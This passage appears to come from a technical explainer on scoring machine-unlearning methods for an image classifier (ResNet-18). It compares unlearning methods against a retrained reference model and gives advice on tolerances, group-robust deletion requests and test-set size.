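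The same calculation for sea on ResNet-18 gives average gaps of 9.4 points for fine-tuning, 10.9 for UNSIR, 15.6 for SSD, 22.8 for the teacher method and 30.9 for amnesiac. The original model, with no unlearning applied, has an average gap of 14.9 points, which would rank it third, above SSD, the teacher method and amnesiac. Its retained and forget accuracy are close to the retrained model's, and only its membership score, which is 39 points too high, shows that nothing was unlearned.

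The owner should include the original model in every scorecard and judge each measure separately, with a tolerance based on several retrained models. The retrained model's accuracy on rockets varied by 3.4 points, so fine-tuning's gap of 1.0 is well within the normal range and the teacher method's gap of 4.3 is slightly outside it. The scorecard should also list retained accuracy on the sibling subclasses separately, which Foster and colleagues don't report, along with the label counts and the results of the test with a new final layer.

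### What to add for a group-robust request

If the owner deleted only some of the rockets and wants the classifier to go on recognising them, the scorecard needs different references.

| Measure | Reference |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the affected group | Original model |
| Test accuracy of every other group, and the lowest of them all | Original model |
| Accuracy on deleted images minus accuracy on new images of the group | Model retrained with reweighting |
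| Membership score for deleted images and for new images of the group | Model retrained with reweighting |

The owner should also state how many test images each group has. With 50 images and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, so a drop to 30% might not be detected. For small groups, the owner may have to collect more test images before claiming that the deletion did no harm.
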